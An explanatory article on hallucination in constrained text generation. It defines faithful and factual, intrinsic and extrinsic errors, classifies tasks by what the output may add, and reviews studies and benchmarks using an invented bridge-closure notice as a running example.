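# Hallucination in constrained text generation: summarising, expanding a synopsis and writing from keywords

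## What hallucination means when a text is written from a source

Hallucination is the usual name for unsupported statements in text written by a large language model. Such a model is a program, like ChatGPT or Claude, that produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Many prompts include a source to write from, such as a document to summarise, a synopsis to expand into an article, or a few keywords to use in a sentence. Whoever supplies the source normally expects the output to keep to it, but the output may contain a changed date or an invented quotation, in a sentence as fluent as the rest.

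### How a language model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for what comes next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the most likely next tokens are "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) and "that" (0.08). The program picks a token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. If it adds "all", the model then computes new probabilities, with "the" now at 0.77, and the program picks again. This repeats until it picks a token that marks the end of the text.

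If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is a product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor depends on the entire prompt, x, and on every token the model has already produced. The source enters only as part of x. Suppose the prompt contains a notice about a six-week bridge closure, and the output so far reads "The bridge will close for six". The notice makes "weeks" much more likely than "months", but "months" keeps a little probability, so the model will occasionally sample it. The model then continues from "six months". No step compares the finished statement with the notice.

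Users can often adjust a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. A temperature of 0.1 raises the 0.44 in the textbook example to 0.95. The output becomes more predictable, which helps when the most likely token is right but makes the mistake more frequent when it is wrong. Jurafsky and Martin observe that basic training teaches a model to produce predictable and coherent text but cannot ensure that the text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that human speakers also produce one word at a time, which is a reason not to blame the word-by-word procedure alone.

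### Three texts from one notice

The following notice is invented, and later examples return to it.

> Fernby Council will close Mill Lane bridge from 3 March for six weeks. Repairs will cost £420,000. Buses will use Station Road.

A model asked for a one-sentence summary might produce this:

> Mill Lane bridge will close for six weeks from 3 March, and buses will use Station Road.

Asked for a short news article, it might produce this:

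> Mill Lane bridge in Fernby will close on 3 March for repairs costing £420,000. Engineers found cracks in two of its arches last autumn. Buses will use Station Road until the bridge reopens in mid-April. "We are sorry for the disruption," a council spokesman said.

And a model that has only four keywords from the notice (bridge, buses, March, Station Road) might write:

> From March, buses will cross the bridge to reach Station Road.

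Everything in the summary is in the notice. The article keeps the notice's facts but adds the cracks and the apology. Its mid-April reopening can be worked out from the notice, since six weeks from 3 March ends on 14 April. The keyword sentence uses all four words but reverses the situation, since the bridge is shut from 3 March. The four words alone do not rule that sentence out, so whether it is an error depends on what the model was given and what the task allowed it to add.

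### Faithful and factual

A statement is faithful if the source supports it and factual if it is true of the world. It can be one without the other because sources contain mistakes and leave things out. Suppose the clerk who typed the Fernby notice swapped two digits in the amount of the repair contract, which is really £240,000, and the notice omits that the bridge dates from 1887. A statement in a summary of the notice could then be faithful only, factual only, both or neither.

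| Statement in the output | Faithful? | Factual? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge will close from 3 March. | Yes | Yes | It is in the notice and it is true. |
| Repairs will cost £420,000. | Yes | No | It repeats the clerk's mistake. |
| The bridge dates from 1887. | No | Yes | It is true but absent from the notice. |
| The bridge will close for six months. | No | No | The notice gives six weeks, which is correct. |

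Someone who has only the notice can fill in the "Faithful?" column but not the other one, because judging whether a statement is factual takes outside evidence, here the contract or the council's records. A statement can even be factual because it departs from the source. "Repairs will cost £240,000" contradicts the notice but is correct. An editor might welcome the correction, but it is still unfaithful to the notice.

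Researchers do not always distinguish faithfulness from factuality. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) define faithfulness as agreement with the source and factuality as agreement with the world, and they note that other authors treat the source as the "fact". In those authors' papers, a score for factual correctness measures faithfulness, so the £420,000 would get full marks.

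### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Unfaithful statements come in two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts or misstates the source, as "six months" does. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as the cracks in the arches or the spokesman's apology. The date of 1887 is also extrinsic, although it is true. Someone checking the text can use the notice to correct "six months", but not to find out whether the arches have cracks.

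Ji and colleagues trace the word "hallucination" to computer vision, where it described a useful technique for filling in detail that a blurred image lacks. Researchers in machine translation then used it for translations unrelated to the original sentence, according to Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*.

The intrinsic and extrinsic labels came into common use in summarisation research. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They counted a summary as hallucinated if the article did not support any one span of its words, but exempted paraphrases and anything a reader could infer. One article covers Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, and a system's summary of it included the phrase "Former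 London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan appears in the article as Goldsmith's likely rival, and the mayor it mentions is Boris Johnson. This is an intrinsic hallucination because the system combined pieces of the article into a claim the article does not support. Another system dated the election to 2016, which is correct but an extrinsic hallucination because the year does not appear in the article. Maynez and colleagues called such true additions factual hallucinations and were willing to accept them if they improved the summary, though they noted that researchers had not reached a consensus on this.

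Two years later, the survey by Ji and colleagues applied the labels to other tasks, including dialogue, translation and writing from data tables. In its summarisation example, US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, according to the source. A summary that dates the approval to 2021 is intrinsically hallucinated. A summary with the sentence "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine" is extrinsically hallucinated, because the source does not mention China.

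The survey also moved the boundary slightly by defining intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the source and extrinsic ones as those that cannot be verified from it. The phrase about Khan fits the older description better than the survey's because, according to the 2020 paper, the article does not confirm that he was ever mayor. Including "contradicts or misstates" in the definition of intrinsic hallucination keeps such scrambled statements in that category.

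### Other meanings of the same words

Researchers have since used "hallucination" in different ways. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions and found no consistent one. The disagreement that causes readers the most trouble is over the meaning of "extrinsic".

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, keeps the labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changes what they refer to. Three of its authors had worked on the 2022 survey. The paper defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. An intrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the input, either because it contradicts the input or because the input does not support it. Weng (2024), in *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs*, had already tied "extrinsic" to the training data.

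Bang and colleagues also argue that hallucination and factuality are separate problems. They reason that truth about the world needs an outside authority, which may be disputed and changes with time, while the input and the training data are fixed. In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games that answer is wrong, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. In another example, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks where they took place according to that document. The model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document, so they class it as an intrinsic hallucination.

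The cracks in the Fernby article are extrinsic by the 2022 survey's definitions. By the *HalluLens* definitions they are at least intrinsic, because the input does not support them. But *HalluLens* also describes extrinsic content as something the input can neither support nor refute, so the boundary between the two is unclear. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) follows the *HalluLens* usage and studies intrinsic hallucination using RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which annotators marked both passages that conflict with the source and passages that merely lack support in it. Its "intrinsic" figures therefore cover additions as well as contradictions, and are not comparable with those from a study that follows the survey.

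Kalai and colleagues instead use "hallucination" to mean plausible falsehoods. Their opening example involves no source text. They asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times and got three wrong dates. By that standard, the bridge's date of 1887 is not a hallucination because it is true, while the £420,000 is one because it is false, even though it was copied from the notice. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent content that is inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. It also describes a scheme by Huang and colleagues that counts ignoring an instruction as hallucination, such as writing a paragraph when the user asked for one sentence, even though every statement in that paragraph could be both faithful and true.

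In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) would limit the term to errors that a model states with confidence. Only 35% of the papers they audited define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate, and four reported doing so in their own work.

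Liu and colleagues try to reconcile the definitions by requiring each to specify its reference, meaning whatever counts as true for the task, and a rule for conflicts between references. Their example is a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. A model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might not. In Fernby, "Repairs will cost £240,000" is false if the notice prevails and true if the contract does. Claims can also be unknown under their scheme, and only a false claim makes a text hallucinated. The cracks would then be a hallucination if the notice counts as a complete account of the closure, and unknown if it is only a partial one. I find this the most useful of the later proposals for anyone setting a task, because the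 prompt can state which definition applies.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) reject the word "hallucination" in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, calling it an inapt metaphor because it suggests a system that misperceives the world and then describes what it "sees". Alternatives include "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory, and "fabrication", which 40.46% of researchers preferred in a study that Kim and colleagues cite.

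### The meanings used from here on

A person who sets a writing task has the source but almost never has the training data. Even specialists need a substitute for it. Weng notes that searching the training data for every output would take too many resources, and Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia instead. The source-based meanings of hallucination are therefore the practical ones for judging a summary or an article.

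A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that the permitted material does not support. The permitted material is the source and anything else the prompt allows the model to use. If the prompt for the Fernby article invited background knowledge, the date of 1887 would be unfaithful to the notice but would not be a hallucination. "Faithful" and "factual" have the meanings given in the table above. "Intrinsic" describes statements that contradict or misstate the source, and "extrinsic" describes statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts, regardless of what the training data contains.

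If the notice is the only permitted material, the Fernby article contains two hallucinations, the cracks and the apology, and both are extrinsic. The sentence about buses crossing the bridge is an intrinsic hallucination if the model was supposed to follow the notice. If the model had only the four keywords and the sentence was meant as news, it is an extrinsic hallucination, because the keywords don't show whether the bridge is open.

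## Classifying the task by what the output may add

The sentence about cracks in the arches is a hallucination in a news article about Mill Lane bridge, but it would be welcome in a short story based on the notice, because a story needs incidents and the notice contains only one. Anyone counting hallucinations must therefore first decide what the task allows the model to add.

The problem also arises when every sentence has to be true. A model summarising a medical abstract about a bronchodilator trial might add "A bronchodilator is a drug that widens the airways." A specialist who wanted a strict summary would delete the sentence, while the editor of a leaflet for patients would insist on it.

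Human writers add a lot of this material. For *PlainQAFact*, You and Guo (2025) had annotators with biomedical degrees compare 200 plain-language medical summaries with the scientific abstracts of the same work. Of the 2,740 sentences, 44% were added explanations, and the abstracts did not directly support 66% of those. This means 29% of all sentences would count as hallucinations under the rules of strict summarising, although You and Guo assume the summaries are accurate because the same authors wrote both texts. These percentages are approximate because the annotators agreed only moderately on which sentences were explanations.

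### Compression, transduction and creation

In *Compression, Transduction, and Creation*, Deng, Tan and colleagues (2021) sort writing tasks by how the information changes from input to output. In compression, the output gives only the most important information in the input. Summarising is the standard case. In transduction, such as translation, the output keeps all of the information and adds none, but changes its form. In creation, such as dialogue, the output adds new information.

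Deng (2021), in an explainer with the same title, writes the three classes as x > y, x = y and x < y, where x is the input, y is the output and the symbols compare how much information each contains. So a German translation of the Fernby notice is still transduction, even if it is longer than the English.

Each class has its own scores, and all of them use information alignment, the extent to which one text supports the information in another. If text a has N tokens, its alignment to b is a list of N numbers:

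align(a → b) = ⟨α₁, α₂, …, α_N⟩

Each α is the confidence, from 0 to 1, that b supports the information in that token. The direction matters because align(summary → notice) checks each word of the summary against the notice, while align(notice → summary) measures how much of the notice the summary covers. Deng and colleagues use language models to estimate these numbers. In the examples below, each word is a token with an α of 1 or 0 assigned by hand.

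**Consistency**, a score for compression, is the average alignment of the output to the input:

consistency(y, x) = mean(align(y → x))

"Mill Lane bridge will close for six months" has eight words, and the notice supports all of them except "months". Its consistency is 7/8, or 0.875. The score is high even though the sentence would mislead anyone planning a journey, because one wrong word barely lowers an average over words. Compression also has a relevance score, which multiplies consistency by mean(align(r → y)), where r is a human-written summary. A faithful summary of trivial points therefore gets a low relevance score.

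**Preservation**, the score for transduction, requires high alignment in both directions. It is a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

preservation(y, x) = 2PR / (P + R), where P = mean(align(y → x)) and R = mean(align(x → y))

Take the one-sentence summary from the previous section: "Mill Lane bridge will close for six weeks from 3 March, and buses will use Station Road." The notice supports all 17 words, so P is 1. The summary covers 16 of the notice's 22 words, because it leaves out "Fernby Council" and the sentence about the cost. R is therefore 0.73 and preservation is 0.84. As a summary the sentence has perfect consistency, but as a rewriting of the notice it is incomplete. (The published formula omits the 2, which halves every score but leaves the ranking of texts unchanged.)

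**Groundedness**, a score for creation, measures how much the output uses some additional context, c, such as an encyclopedia article that a chatbot can draw on:

groundedness(y, c) = sum(align(y → c))

Deng and colleagues use a sum here because a creation task allows new information, so they want to measure the amount of supported content rather than its density. They calculate a related score, engagingness, in the same way from the conversation and the context together. On PersonaChat, a set of chatbot conversations, one version of engagingness correlated with human ratings at 0.50 when it used the sum and 0.15 when it used the mean. Reply length alone also predicted the ratings fairly well.

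However, adding invented words does not lower a sum. Suppose the notice is c and the output is "Mill Lane bridge in Fernby will close on 3 March for repairs costing £420,000." The notice supports all 14 words, so groundedness is 14. Adding the ten-word sentence about the cracks, which scores 0 for each word, leaves groundedness at 14, while the mean score per word falls from 1 to 0.58. Groundedness can show whether a chatbot uses its material, but a newspaper editor needs a score that falls when the model makes something up.

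### Where common tasks belong

Deng classifies summarising and data-to-text (turning a table or data fields into sentences) as compression. Translation, paraphrase and style transfer are classified as transduction, and dialogue and story generation as creation. Most other tasks can be classified by the same test.

| Task | Source | Class | What the output may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | A document | Compression | Nothing |
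| Data-to-text | A table or data fields | Compression, or transduction if every field must appear | Only the wording that turns data into sentences |
| Rewriting | A text | Transduction | New wording |
| Summary expansion | A synopsis | Mixed | Depends on the genre and the permitted material |
| Continuation | The opening of a text | Creation | New statements or events that fit the opening |
| Keyword-to-text | A few words | Creation | At least the relation between the words |

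Some everyday requests fit more than one class. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording how researchers tested a system, lists simplification that preserves the meaning and simplification that shortens the text as separate tasks. Someone who asks a model to "simplify the notice" has not said whether the model may leave out the cost of the repairs.

In data-to-text, the strict rule can exclude sentences that readers would like. Ji and colleagues report that tolerance for hallucination is very low in summarising and data-to-text, and higher in dialogue, where the system should also be engaging. In one of their examples, a report written from a table of basketball results includes the claim that Houston has won six of its last seven games, which the table does not show. A sports editor might want that sentence, but would have to supply the earlier results.

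The table puts keyword-to-text under creation because the output has to add claims that the keywords don't support. A sentence about buses and a bridge needs a verb, for example, and "buses cross the bridge" and "buses avoid the bridge" make opposite claims. *A Survey of Natural Language Generation* (2021) instead includes writing from a few words in a separate class for text expansion, and describes the additions as elements like conjunctions and prepositions.

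### Articles written from a synopsis

An article written from a synopsis does not fit any one class. It must keep the main points, as a translation does, but it is longer than its source, which usually means adding information. In a news article, the model must not invent that information. The rating guidelines of *LCFO* (2024), a benchmark that includes summary expansion, require the core ideas to stay the same but allow added details, which suits a screenplay better than council news.

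The Fernby article in the previous section covers almost everything in the notice, so it would pass a check for missing points. Its consistency is only 0.56, because 20 of its 45 words describe the added cracks and spokesman's apology. Adding harmless background that the editor wanted would also lower consistency. In the scheme of Deng and colleagues, additions should be grounded in the context c, but the Fernby task has no c, so the model has only the notice and whatever it learned in training.

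Some expansion tasks don't specify whether the output may add facts. *A Benchmark for Text Expansion* (2023) has models insert modifiers that make a text more concrete and vivid, without checking the facts. A model could satisfy that request by writing "the crumbling Mill Lane bridge". The paper acknowledges the problem and suggests allowing factual modifiers only where there is clear evidence for them.

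Besides the class, the person setting tasks like these has to consider the length of the output, the use of outside knowledge and whether readers will take the text as fact.

### How much longer is the output than the source?

A text can be made longer without adding information. *Information Satisfaction* (2026), a paper on evaluating summaries, prompts a model to make a summary about 50% longer without adding anything that the original summary does not contain or directly imply. It uses another prompt to get a version about 50% shorter that keeps every key fact.

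A model can stretch a short source only so far. Without its two invented sentences, the Fernby article has 25 words, barely more than the notice's 22. A 400-word article would be about eighteen times as long as the notice, and a model could reach that length only through repetition, general explanation or invention. It helps to compare the source's length with the requested length before sending the prompt. If the gap is large, the user can supply more material, ask for fewer words or permit additions of a stated kind.

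### May the model use outside knowledge?

Human judges find it hard to settle this question after the text is written. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of model summaries that people annotated for hallucination, includes a "benign" label. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that this label covers information that is absent from the article but supported by world knowledge. The bridge's date of 1887 would be benign. Agreement between annotators was low on this label and on "questionable", the label for unclear cases. If the prompt included a rule on such additions, annotators would at least know whether they were allowed.

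If outside knowledge is allowed, the prompt should specify the permitted sources so that a checker can use the same material. You and Guo measured how well an automatic checker separated accurate summaries from altered ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For summaries made only of sentences that simplify the abstract, the checker scored 94.8 using the abstract alone. For summaries made only of added explanations, it scored 72.7 using the abstract alone and 81.0 when it also used medical textbooks and a clinical reference work.

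The prompt also needs a rule for disagreements between sources. Liu and colleagues require a definition of hallucination to state the reference, the rule for conflicts and the view, which is the part of the reference the model can see. Suppose an editor judges the Fernby article against the repair contract but gives the model only the notice. The model will write £420,000, and the editor will mark it wrong even though the model followed its source. The editor can fix this by putting the contract in the prompt and stating that it overrides the notice.

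*HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that specifies all three components, gives a reason to state the rule explicitly. The models it tested consistently favoured testimony in their environment over what they had observed directly.

### Will readers take the text as fact?

Fiction does not present its statements as fact, so a model writing a short story from the Fernby notice can invent a baker who has crossed the bridge every morning for forty years. Having her drive over the bridge during the closure would still be a mistake, but it would be an inconsistency in the plot. Whether the model may invent such details depends on how the text will reach its readers, since the same paragraph would mislead them on a news page.

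A text can also be a story in form and factual in content. *Hallucination or Creativity* (Argese, Lisena and Troncy, 2026) examined stories that a system wrote from scientific papers for various audiences. One story introduced HERMES, a framework for analysing medical images, by comparing it to the Greek messenger god. A detector flagged the comparison as a hallucination but missed a real error in the same story, the expansion of "FM" as "flash memory" instead of "foundation models".

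Argese and colleagues also tried GPT 5.1 as an LLM judge. It came closer to human judgement than a smaller model had, but it still marked harmless context as hallucinated if it was not in the source paper. They inspected examples by hand and did not report error rates for the detectors, so the study gives examples of how such checks fail but does not measure how often they do. For this kind of task, the prompt can allow analogies and require every claim about the research to come from the source paper.

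### Constraints on content and on form

Prompts usually include other requirements, such as a word limit or a phrase that must appear. *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2022) distinguishes conditions, which are testable statements about the input, from constraints, which are testable statements about the output. In summarisation, the document is the condition and a maximum length is one of the constraints. The paper also classes faithfulness as a constraint, alongside readability and politeness.

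For hallucination, it is more useful to separate constraints on content, which limit what the output may state, from constraints on form, which limit its wording, length or layout. A short program can count words or search for a phrase, but checking content means comparing the output with the source.

Published schemes use the word "content" in other ways, which can mislead someone comparing test results:

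- In *MulDimIF*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) use it for required keywords, punctuation and identifiers.
- *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) uses "content control" for format, length and vocabulary.
- *MCJudgeBench* (2026) puts required words under "lexicon" and uses "content" for the kind of text, such as a summary or a report.
- *IF-RewardBench* (2026) uses it for topic, subject and entity. This is the closest to the meaning here, and the benchmark describes word counts as typically independent of content.

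Ye and colleagues tested 18 models, now superseded, on requirements that a program could check. Average accuracy fell from 80.82% when a prompt had one type of constraint to 36.76% when it had four. These figures don't measure hallucination. "From March, buses will cross the bridge to reach Station Road" contains all four Fernby keywords, so it would pass a keyword check whether or not it is true. Some systems force the required words into the text, a method called lexically constrained decoding, but that does not make the resulting sentence true.

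A constraint on form can also force the model to add content. If the prompt for a Fernby summary requires the word "engineers", the model has to mention people who do not appear in the notice. When two requirements may conflict, the prompt should state which one takes priority.

### Specifications for the three Fernby tasks

A specification that settles these points can be short enough to use as the prompt itself. For the one-sentence summary, it might read:

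> Summarise the notice below in one sentence of no more than 20 words. Include the dates of the closure and the bus diversion. You may leave out the cost. Add nothing that isn't in the notice, even if you know it to be true. If the sentence is too long, leave out the bus diversion.

The article has to include everything in the notice, and its specification needs a rule for what happens when the facts run out:

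> Write a news article of up to 50 words from the notice below. Readers will take every statement as fact. Include every fact in the notice. You may add dates that follow from it, such as the date of reopening. Do not add causes, history or quotations. If you run out of facts, write a shorter article.

For the keyword sentence, the specification depends on the use. A newspaper would have to supply the notice as well. For a language exercise, the keywords are enough:

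> Write one sentence for an English lesson using all of "bridge", "buses", "March" and "Station Road", even if that makes it longer than usual. Students will be told the sentence is fictional, so you may invent the situation, but it must make sense.

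## Deciding whether a statement counts as a hallucination

Once it is clear what the prompt allows the model to add, someone still has to decide which statements in the output are supported. It is easier to judge claims, the smallest statements that a reader can check separately, than whole sentences, because a sentence can mix supported and unsupported claims. For example, "Buses will use Station Road while engineers repair the cracked arches" mentions a diversion that is in the Fernby notice and cracks that are not.

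### Checking one claim at a time

1. Split the output into claims, and reword each one so that it makes sense alone.
2. Find the words in the source that bear on the claim.
3. Ask whether those words entail the claim, meaning that it must be true if they are.
4. If they do, label the claim supported. If not, label it intrinsic or extrinsic, depending on whether it conflicts with the source or adds to it.
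5. Compare any unsupported claim with whatever else the prompt allows the model to use. If the claim has support there, it is not a hallucination.

The rewording matters because a reader can't check a sentence like "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and when he was 25. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* and offer a simple test for the third step. A claim s passes if an ordinary reader would agree with the statement "According to P, s", where P is the passage. Deciding this may take some reasoning. In one of their harder cases, the source gives the running times of three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The three times add up to 558, but the reader also has to know that those films make up the trilogy.

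The table applies the procedure to the news article from the first section, with the notice as the only permitted material.

| Claim in the article | Relevant words in the notice | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane bridge is in Fernby. | "Fernby Council will close Mill Lane bridge" | Supported by inference |
| The bridge will close on 3 March. | "from 3 March" | Supported |
| The closure is for repairs. | The first two sentences together | Supported by inference |
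| The repairs will cost £420,000. | "Repairs will cost £420,000" | Supported |
| Engineers found cracks in two of the bridge's arches last autumn. | None | Extrinsic hallucination |
| Buses will use Station Road until the bridge reopens. | "Buses will use Station Road" | Supported by inference |
| The bridge will reopen in mid-April. | "from 3 March for six weeks" | Supported by arithmetic |
| A council spokesman apologised for the disruption. | None | Extrinsic hallucination |

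Two of the eight claims (25%) are hallucinations. But the claim about the engineers could be split into three: they found cracks, the cracks are in two arches, and they found them last autumn. Four of the ten claims (40%) in the same article would then be hallucinations. People who want to compare results have to agree on how finely to split claims.

### Types of error

The label "intrinsic" shows that a claim misstates the source but not how. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) lists seven more specific types of error, using "factual" to mean faithful to the source. Its examples are based on a passage about the 2019 approval of an Ebola vaccine, which also appears in the survey by Ji and colleagues. A relation error would be stating that the regulator rejected the vaccine instead of approving it. An entity error replaces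 the Ebola vaccine with a COVID-19 vaccine, and a circumstance error moves the approval to 2014. Coreference errors are pronouns with a wrong or missing referent, while link errors put events in the wrong order or connect them wrongly. The other two types are out-of-article errors, which are extrinsic hallucinations, and grammar so bad that the sentence is meaningless.

To illustrate the types with the Fernby notice, we add two sentences to it for this table only: "If the weather stays dry, the bridge may reopen early. Traders fear they will lose customers."

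| Error | Example in an output | Closest type in Pagnoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | The council will close Station Road bridge. | Entity |
| Wrong number or date | The bridge will close from 13 March. | Circumstance |
| Wrong relation | Buses will avoid Station Road. | Relation |
| Lost condition or hedge | The bridge will reopen early. | Circumstance |
| Wrong attribution | The council fears that traders will lose customers. | Entity |
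| Merged events | The bus diversion will cost £420,000. | Entity |
| Invented detail | Engineers found cracks in two arches. | Out of article |

All of these are intrinsic except the invented detail. Merged events are easy to miss because every piece of the sentence is in the source. One passage in *FaithBench* mentions the song "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and then James Taylor's album *Hourglass*. GPT-4o's summary puts the song on Taylor's album.

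Pagnoni and colleagues had crowd workers classify the errors in 2,250 news summaries from now-outdated systems. The most common were out-of-article and entity errors in one-sentence summaries, and entity and coreference errors in summaries of about three sentences. Newer models make different mistakes. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton (2024) studied summaries that GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, wrote of everyday conversations. Of these models' errors in referring to people and things, 58% attributed a statement or piece of information to the wrong source, compared with 5% for BART, an older summariser.

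### Omissions

"Mill Lane bridge will close from 3 March" is faithful to the notice, but a reader could conclude that the bridge is closing permanently. The procedure above won't catch this, because it starts from the claims in the output and the notice fully supports this one. To find omissions, a checker has to list the facts that readers need from the source and look for each in the output. Omissions are best recorded separately from hallucinations, because they are fixed by adding the missing fact.

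Some omissions create a hallucination. "The bridge will reopen early" leaves out the dry weather and the word "may", which makes the claim stronger than the one in the source. Published error rates may also include other omissions. Ramprasad and colleagues count a "missed detail" as an error when leaving out something important makes a summary incorrect.

### Unsupported interpretation

Errors may not be in the names, numbers and dates, which are the easiest claims to check. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three tools on the kind of document research that reporters do. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They wrote five queries, ranging from a broad question about the main arguments for a ban to a request for the arguments in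 one court case with testimony, data and page numbers. They ran each query with 10, 100 and 300 documents.

The tools were ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google product that finds relevant passages in the user's documents and cites them. ChatGPT accepted only 100 documents, so it produced 10 responses while the others produced 15 each. One researcher checked all 40 responses sentence by sentence.

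Twelve responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination: four of ten from ChatGPT, six of 15 from Gemini and two of 15 from NotebookLM. These responses usually had more than one, averaging four for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. Hagar and colleagues rated half of the hallucinations as moderate, meaning false but plausible, and 14% as alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT presented the possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim that was not in the document it cited.

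Most of the errors were unsupported interpretations. The tools described an article as "written for a general audience" or a court filing as "intended for legal practitioners" when nothing in the documents showed this. They also presented opinions as facts, such as a senator's view of the dangers of TikTok, given at a hearing. Hagar and colleagues' results also include several fabricated quotations, so their conclusion that the models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations" is slightly overstated.

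The percentages are only a rough guide because the study had so few responses, all on one topic, and a single annotator. The tools also handle documents differently, so the study can't show whether NotebookLM did better because of its model or its citations. The kinds of error are more useful to an editor than the percentages. A fact-checker who looks up every name and figure could still miss the errors in "The council's notice, aimed at commuters, warns of disruption", since the Fernby notice names no audience and gives no warning.

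### Benign, questionable and unwanted additions

The annotators of *FaithBench* didn't treat every unsupported statement as a fault. Besides "consistent", for text that the passage supports, they had four labels:

- **Questionable** text is not clearly a hallucination, and people may disagree about it. One example is a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes that becomes "almost 3 hours".
- **Benign** text is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it. If the passage mentions "President Biden", the name "Joe Biden" is benign.
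- **Unwanted intrinsic** text contradicts the passage. "I ate the pizza" becomes "I tossed away the pizza."
- **Unwanted extrinsic** text has no support in the passage, does not follow from it and is not factual. "I ordered a pizza" becomes "The pizza is yummy."

The last label is narrower than "extrinsic" as defined in the first section, which also covers true additions.

The researchers took their passages from Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard, a public ranking of models based on their summaries. Some passages are meant to mislead models, such as a description of two unrelated people with the same profession. Ten models from eight families had summarised each passage. To avoid spending time on obvious cases, the researchers ran five automatic detectors on the summaries and kept 115 passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. They then removed passages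 that were inconsistent or cluttered with captions and advertisements, along with some that required knowledge of European sports. This left 75 passages and 750 summaries.

Eleven people annotated the summaries, about half of them graduate students and the rest machine learning engineers. Most were experts in detecting hallucinations. Two or three annotators marked the suspect words in each summary, chose a label and explained their choice. They worked independently at first and then discussed their disagreements, but they didn't have to reach agreement. Before the discussion, even these experts sometimes agreed no more often than they would have by chance.

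Each summary has the worst label given to any part of it. The table shows the percentage of summaries that count as hallucinated under three rules, from the most lenient to the strictest.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0 | 53.3 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.0 | 54.7 | 68.0 |
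| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 48.0 | 61.3 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3 | 66.7 | 77.3 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 56.0 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 65.3 | 74.7 | 80.0 |
| Command-R | 68.0 | 84.0 | 92.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.3 | 77.3 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3 | 78.7 | 85.3 |

The researchers chose summaries that detectors found hard to judge, so these rates don't represent ordinary documents. All ten models are also out of date. But the table shows that the models' ranking depends on which hallucinations count. Claude-3.5-Sonnet ties for third when only unwanted hallucinations count and falls to seventh when benign ones count too. GPT-3.5-Turbo moves from second to first.

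### Where the experts disagreed

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, argue that the labels "benign" and "questionable" are too vague, since each depends on what a reader would accept. They reviewed some of the disputed sentences, including one from a summary about a day of golf with five holes-in-one, which equalled a record. The sentence credited the record to Camilo Villegas, who had scored two of the five. Of the four annotators, one had called the sentence benign and two questionable. Ding and colleagues label it fabricated, because the record belonged to the whole day's play.

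Annotators could be wrong even when they all agreed. In one passage, Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". The summary has "Syrian airspace" instead. Every annotator marked this as unwanted, but Ding and colleagues consider it ambiguous because of the word "its". A separate paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, also reports some mistaken labels in the collection.

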